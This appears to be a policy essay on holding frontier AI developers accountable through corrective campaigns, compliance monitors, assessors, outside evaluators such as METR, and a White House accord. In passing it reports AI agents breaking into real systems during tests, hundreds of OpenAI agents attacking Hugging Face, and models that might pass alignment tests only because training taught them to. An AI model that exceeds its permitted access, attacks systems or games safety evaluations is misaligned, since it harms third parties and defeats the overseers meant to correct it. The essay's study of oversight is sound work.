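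The evidence that a campaign changes what a company builds is the weakest. Warner-Lambert didn't have to change Listerine's formula, and the tobacco companies went on selling cigarettes. In the Italian example, losing the data of 1.2 million people would make almost no difference to a model trained on text from all over the world. A campaign could influence the product indirectly if a developer built better privacy controls to avoid many objections, but OpenAI had added its objection form before either campaign was due.

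Ireland's regulator has had more effect on products by talking to companies before launch. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this as a voluntary arrangement meant to influence design before a company starts using people's data. For instance, before ChatGPT Agent launched in the EU in July 2025, the regulator reviewed OpenAI's assessment of the privacy risks and obtained clearer information for users, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

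The Data Protection Commission reported a larger change in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (December 4, 2026). Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, and promised not to after the regulator objected. The regulator did not name them, so outsiders cannot check whether they keep the promise. The commitment still protects people who never hear about it, including those who write to someone who uses an AI agent. In the same statement, the regulator reminded people that they can opt out of having their data used for training. A compelled campaign would have spread that message much more widely.

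### Why a campaign does little about frontier-level risk

Both Italian orders concerned personal data, so even people who learned everything in the campaign would be no better protected against a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A campaign about those risks would not protect them either, because people cannot make a frontier model safer by filling in a form.

Delay could be a bigger problem for campaigns about AI models than for earlier campaigns about consumer products. Listerine's formula was the same when the corrective ads ran as when the FTC ordered them, and cigarettes were still deadly after 11 years of litigation. Frontier models change much faster, so a warning about old models could give people a false idea of the new ones.

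A defender of the remedy could reply that members of the public are voters as well as customers. If a court found that a developer had hidden losses of control, a campaign would inform millions of people who never read safety reports, and some would press legislators to act. The developer might also be more careful about what it claims if it could be made to broadcast a correction. Both effects are plausible, but news coverage already spreads the most alarming incidents, as it did after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A paid campaign would therefore add most when the press had missed a story or the public had stopped paying attention.

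These orders are easier to defend when the people who receive the message can act on it. A court could order a developer whose model had been stolen, or whose agents had found flaws in widely used software, to warn hospitals, power companies and software maintainers directly so that they could install updates or disconnect vulnerable systems. Such an order would be more like a product recall notice than the Italian campaign, and it would have to take effect within hours or days to be useful.

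## Monitors and outside assessors inside the company

A company has to open its records to a monitor and let the monitor question its staff, so a monitor can discover more than a public campaign, which can only publicize what the authorities already know. US prosecutors have imposed monitors for more than two decades, mostly on companies that paid bribes, laundered money or committed fraud. No frontier developer is publicly known to have a compulsory safety monitor, though some have voluntarily let in outside evaluators.

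### How a monitorship runs from start to end

Most US monitorships begin with a settlement. The company accepts responsibility, usually pays a penalty and promises to reform, and in return prosecutors postpone or drop the case. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025), issued by the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, sets out how the division's prosecutors choose a monitor.

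The company nominates three to five candidates for monitor and says which one it prefers. Each candidate certifies that they have not worked for the company in the past two years and have no stake in it. The company promises not to hire the monitor for at least two years after the job ends. Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one to a committee, and the Deputy Attorney General's office makes the final decision. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) describes a similar procedure in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

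These checks guard against favouritism as well as conflicts of interest. In 2008 controversy arose over a no-bid monitoring contract worth up to $52 million, which a US attorney in New Jersey had arranged for the consulting firm of former US Attorney General John Ashcroft.

The company pays the monitor, but under Galeotti's memorandum, every agreement must cap the monitor's hourly rates, and prosecutors must approve a cost estimate before each phase of the work.

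The agreement also sets the monitor's mandate. Warin, Diamant and Root, lawyers who advise companies under monitors, describe the purpose as making sure the company obeys the law from then on and has the policies to do so. The monitor draws up a work plan, assembles a team, and writes interim and final reports, according to a guide from the legal publication GIR (2020). The company normally has to give the monitor access to its staff, sites and documents, except for confidential exchanges with its lawyers. At an AI developer, that access would need to include training logs, internal models and records of what test agents did.

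If the company objects to a recommendation, it can usually propose another way to reach the same goal. If the two sides still disagree, the company takes the matter to prosecutors, who can treat an unjustified refusal as a breach of the settlement. Galeotti requires all three parties to meet at least twice a year, and tells prosecutors not to assume bad faith when a company objects.

Disputes over a court-appointed monitor go to the judge. In 2013 a federal judge appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to monitor Apple after finding that it had conspired to raise the price of e-books. Apple objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview senior executives and directors. An appeals court let the monitorship continue, with the understanding that Bromwich would assess Apple's antitrust training and policies, not investigate whether its staff were breaking the law. A frontier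 developer could similarly argue that a monitor of its safety programme may assess its policies but not examine a particular experiment, so the court order would have to include experiments explicitly.

A monitorship ends when its term runs out, unless the authorities end it early or extend it. In Criminal Division settlements, the company's leaders must then certify, under penalty of law, that its compliance programme is effective.

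### Facebook's privacy assessments

An assessor has a narrower job than a monitor. The assessor reviews a programme at fixed intervals, often every two years, with no outside oversight in between, and certifies whether it meets a standard.

The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook required an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, with the FTC's approval, and paid for its work. Facebook had to send the first assessment to the FTC, but later ones only if the agency asked for them.

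The assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned of the Cambridge Analytica data harvesting, which affected as many as 87 million people. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order by, among other things, misleading users about how far they could keep their data from apps their friends used. The assessments had not prevented this conduct or alerted the FTC to it.

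Earlier assessments of Facebook relied heavily on what its managers told the assessor, and the FTC's 2019 order tried to correct this. The assessor now has to gather evidence independently and test samples, and cannot rely mainly on managers' assertions. The assessor also reports to a committee of Facebook's board every quarter, and the FTC can remove the assessor.

When the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the new order in 2023, it cited the new assessor's findings of gaps and weaknesses that posed substantial risks to the public. Those findings are good evidence that the assessments had become more informative, although the company also had a stricter standard to meet under the 2019 order. If the FTC is right, the better assessments did not make Facebook comply.

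An AI safety assessor could repeat the earlier mistake by checking only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, however lax.

### Fewer violations while the monitor is there

The best evidence on monitors comes from *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023). The paper studies 193 settlements between the Justice Department and publicly traded companies from 2001 to 2019, about a third of which required a monitor. It counts each company's later violations, including bribery, banking, fraud and environmental offences, and compares how the numbers changed at companies with and without monitors.

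Companies with a monitor committed 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was there. The average company in the sample had 46 violations over the whole period, so the reduction is about 8 to 12 violations. After the monitor left, violations rose to their earlier level.

Prosecutors did not assign monitors at random, and companies with more serious offences were more likely to get one. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared companies with similar characteristics and settlement terms, and the result held. They also considered whether regulators simply paid less attention to companies that already had a monitor. Among companies subject to environmental inspections, they found no drop in inspections during the monitorship. Still, they could count only violations that someone detected.

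Monitors seem to work by changing how managers treat compliance. Researchers used software to measure how executives talked about ethics and compliance when answering questions on investor calls. The executives' language improved during the monitorship and then slipped back, though the improvement lasted longer when the monitor had done the job before or stayed longer.

The direct cost was about 2% of a company's net income, or $20 million for a company earning $1 billion. Companies with monitors also filed fewer patents, and this effect did persist. Slower innovation normally harms society, but at a frontier developer some of it might help if the company were slowing down to make its tests safer.

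No known study isolates the effect of monitors in banking or product safety, but individual cases illustrate what they can do. In 2014 New York's financial regulator fined Standard Chartered $300 million after a monitor found that the bank's software had failed to flag suspicious transactions. The bank had settled with the regulator two years earlier, and without the monitor the failure might have stayed hidden much longer.

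Boeing, by contrast, settled a criminal case over the 737 MAX in 2021 without an independent monitor. In January 2024, two days before the settlement's term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors concluded that Boeing had breached the settlement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. A monitor might have noticed the weak programme earlier, but would not necessarily have noticed that bolts were missing from an aircraft. Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing hired a compliance consultant instead of a monitor.

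Repeat offending is uncommon in bribery cases. *How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) counts 13 repeat offenders among 240 companies that US authorities had pursued for foreign bribery, about 5%. The low rate doesn't show that monitors work, because the count includes companies with and without them and misses any undiscovered bribes.

The study's results suggest that a temporary monitor would be poorly suited to the risks from frontier models. If a developer has a 5% chance each year of a very serious incident, and a monitor reduces that chance by a fifth, as in the study, it falls to 4%. It returns to 5% when the monitor leaves, and by then the developer's models will probably be more capable. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by stationing inspectors at power plants for as long as the plants operate.

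### The Justice Department's 2025 policy

US prosecutors have become more reluctant to impose monitors. In *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, issued on the same day in May 2025 as the selection rules, Galeotti (2025) told prosecutors to use monitors only when a company could not be expected to reform without "such heavy-handed intervention". He also told them to limit settlements to three years except in very rare cases. The Criminal Division reviewed every existing monitorship to decide whether it was still necessary and ended some early, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025).

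The policy responds to companies' concerns about monitors' costs and conduct. Warin and colleagues note that companies had already raised these concerns in 2009 with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. But the three-year limit is in tension with the finding that longer monitorships had more lasting effects.

A frontier developer facing criminal charges might still get a monitor. Prosecutors must consider whether another regulator already supervises the company closely enough, and no federal agency supervises frontier safety the way bank regulators supervise banks. They must also consider whether a repeat offence would significantly affect US interests, which would be easy to argue after a large cyberattack. The policy does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general or judges, and the first such case may be more likely to come from one of them.

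### The technical committee in the Google search case

A court order requires technical oversight of Google, a frontier developer, but the order is about competition. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The remedies he ordered in 2025 last six years and cover Google's AI products as well. Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, and it must share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies.

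The order creates a technical committee to help the federal government and the states enforce it. Its members must be experts in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics and data security. They cannot work for Google or a competitor in the six months before joining or the year after leaving. The committee recommends security standards for companies that want Google's data, audits those that receive it, and advises on which companies qualify. Google appealed in January 2026.

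A 2002 antitrust settlement required Microsoft to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their software work with Windows. Microsoft paid a committee of three experts, who could inspect its source code. The committee helped establish that Microsoft's documentation was inadequate, and the oversight lasted until 2011 instead of ending in 2007 as planned. A lawyer working alone would have struggled to tell whether thousands of pages of technical documentation were usable.

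Google's committee could probably judge whether a shared dataset exposes people's searches, but it has no mandate to test whether Gemini could help someone carry out a cyberattack. An order creating a similar committee for safety would need a different legal basis, such as a finding that a developer had endangered the public, as California alleges OpenAI did.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026, often using material that Anthropic kept from the public. All of these reviews were voluntary.

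The earlier outside reviews mainly led to changes in documents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a revised version during the review, and METR expected the public version to follow it. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate AI research. METR again expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

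In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version suggested to METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

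Jurkovic and colleagues based this review only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could find weak arguments more easily than facts the company had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. To its credit, it let the criticism appear without redactions, though a company in more trouble might decide differently.

The next review went deeper, but the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

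In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

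Preparing for outside review also led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

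Reviewers from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to more of its work. Researchers from the two groups also investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first described the attack as the work of a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective, but Perez notes that the investigators, and OpenAI in its own technical report, later found that 700 agents had joined the attack.

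These voluntary reviews have changed what developers search, monitor and publish. None is known to have stopped or delayed a release, and there is no good way to measure how much they have reduced frontier-level risk.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators, who work inside a company without belonging to it. He also proposed coordinated checkpoints as models become more capable. According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators.

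Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" the next month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should not own shares in the developer. The company is also working with the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

This is much closer to a monitorship than a review of a finished report is. An evaluator with an employee's access can notice an omission, ask a follow-up question and compare what different teams believe. But Anthropic invited METR, and no public order would stop Anthropic from withdrawing the invitation.

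On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now SpaceX's AI division. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that track what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
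- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' self-policing and called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

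Each company has since agreed to hire its auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards should be in place by the end of January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before its auditor had found anything.

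A developer could make its own promise binding by including the audit in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. For now, the arrangements differ most in who chooses the outsider and what happens if the company stops cooperating.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | Who receives the findings | What makes the company cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department monitor | The company nominates, the department approves | The company and prosecutors | The threat of prosecution |
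| Facebook assessor, 2012 order | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, and the FTC mostly on request | Civil penalties for breaking the order |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, and the public after redactions | Anthropic's own commitment |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | A committee of the company's board | The company's own commitment |

### Independence from the company and from politicians

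An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Companies also pay for Justice Department monitors, but they cannot dismiss a monitor for writing a harsh report. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement, which removes one source of pressure. But METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and that the assessment relied mostly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee.

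An evaluator also depends on the developer to invite it back. A commercial firm is under even more pressure if it has other business with the developer. Accenture, for example, has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluator, fixing its term in advance and collecting the fee from the developer.

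Government control brings a different risk. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants fast progress could then press testers to play down a danger, or to exaggerate one at a company it dislikes. A monitor who answers to a judge would be better protected from both the company and the administration.

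### Too few experts and no agreed test

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the same date, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. METR, one of the best known of these, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its August 2026 funding update, while Anthropic takes in that much revenue in a little over nine hours.

More money would help, but METR staff have said in the past that developers' reluctance to share information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity. A compulsory monitor would remove that obstacle. Gallo and colleagues point out that monitors are often former prosecutors who may not know the business well. At an AI developer, the monitor would need a team that could read code, rerun tests and understand why a result might mislead.

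Even a skilled team has no agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" safety. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that developers do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may also do well on an alignment test because training taught it to pass such tests.

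This is a serious objection to safety certificates like those an assessor would issue. It matters less for a monitor who checks facts, such as whether a test environment had internet access, whether staff reported an escape on time, or whether the company ran the evaluations it described. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, and an outsider could have found that without any theory of alignment.

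### How much the public should learn

Monitors' reports rarely become public. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the release of a redacted report on HSBC, which had accepted a monitor after failing to stop drug cartels from laundering money through the bank. The bank and the Justice Department opposed publication, and an appeals court reversed the order the next year. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* reports that the results of a study Rimmy Tomy co-wrote led Tomy to call for more transparency about monitors.

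Anthropic argues that some of its safety information would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Withholding the details is reasonable when they describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. But Cotra objects that a field cannot develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on judgments whose basis they cannot examine. For example, other researchers cannot check the conclusions of METR's November assessment, because those conclusions rest mostly on redacted evidence.

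Sharing secrets with evaluators also gives thieves new targets. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds a frontier developer's secrets needs to protect them as well as the developer does.

A court order could require the monitor to send the full report to the judge or regulator and to publish a version that lists what it omits and why. The developer could request redactions, but someone else would decide whether to make them.

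### When the monitor finds a danger

A monitor normally has no power to stop a company from acting. If the company ignores a warning, the monitor can only report it to someone who does. A Justice Department monitor reports to prosecutors, and a court-appointed monitor reports to a judge, who can hold the company in contempt. An auditor under the White House accord reports to the board, which may have approved the risky project. OpenAI is a partial exception because the conditions on its restructuring allow its safety committee to halt a release.

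Even with the enforceable right to evidence that Perez proposes, a monitor who waited for a scheduled report to give a warning would be too late. OpenAI needed four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, longer than the attack lasted. To help in this kind of incident, the monitor would have to receive automatic alerts when the company's staff do and report serious ones to the authorities within hours.

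A judge could go further and let the monitor pause a dangerous experiment for, say, 72 hours while the court decides what to do. The monitor would sometimes be wrong, but delaying one experiment by three days harms a developer far less than withdrawing a model from all its customers.
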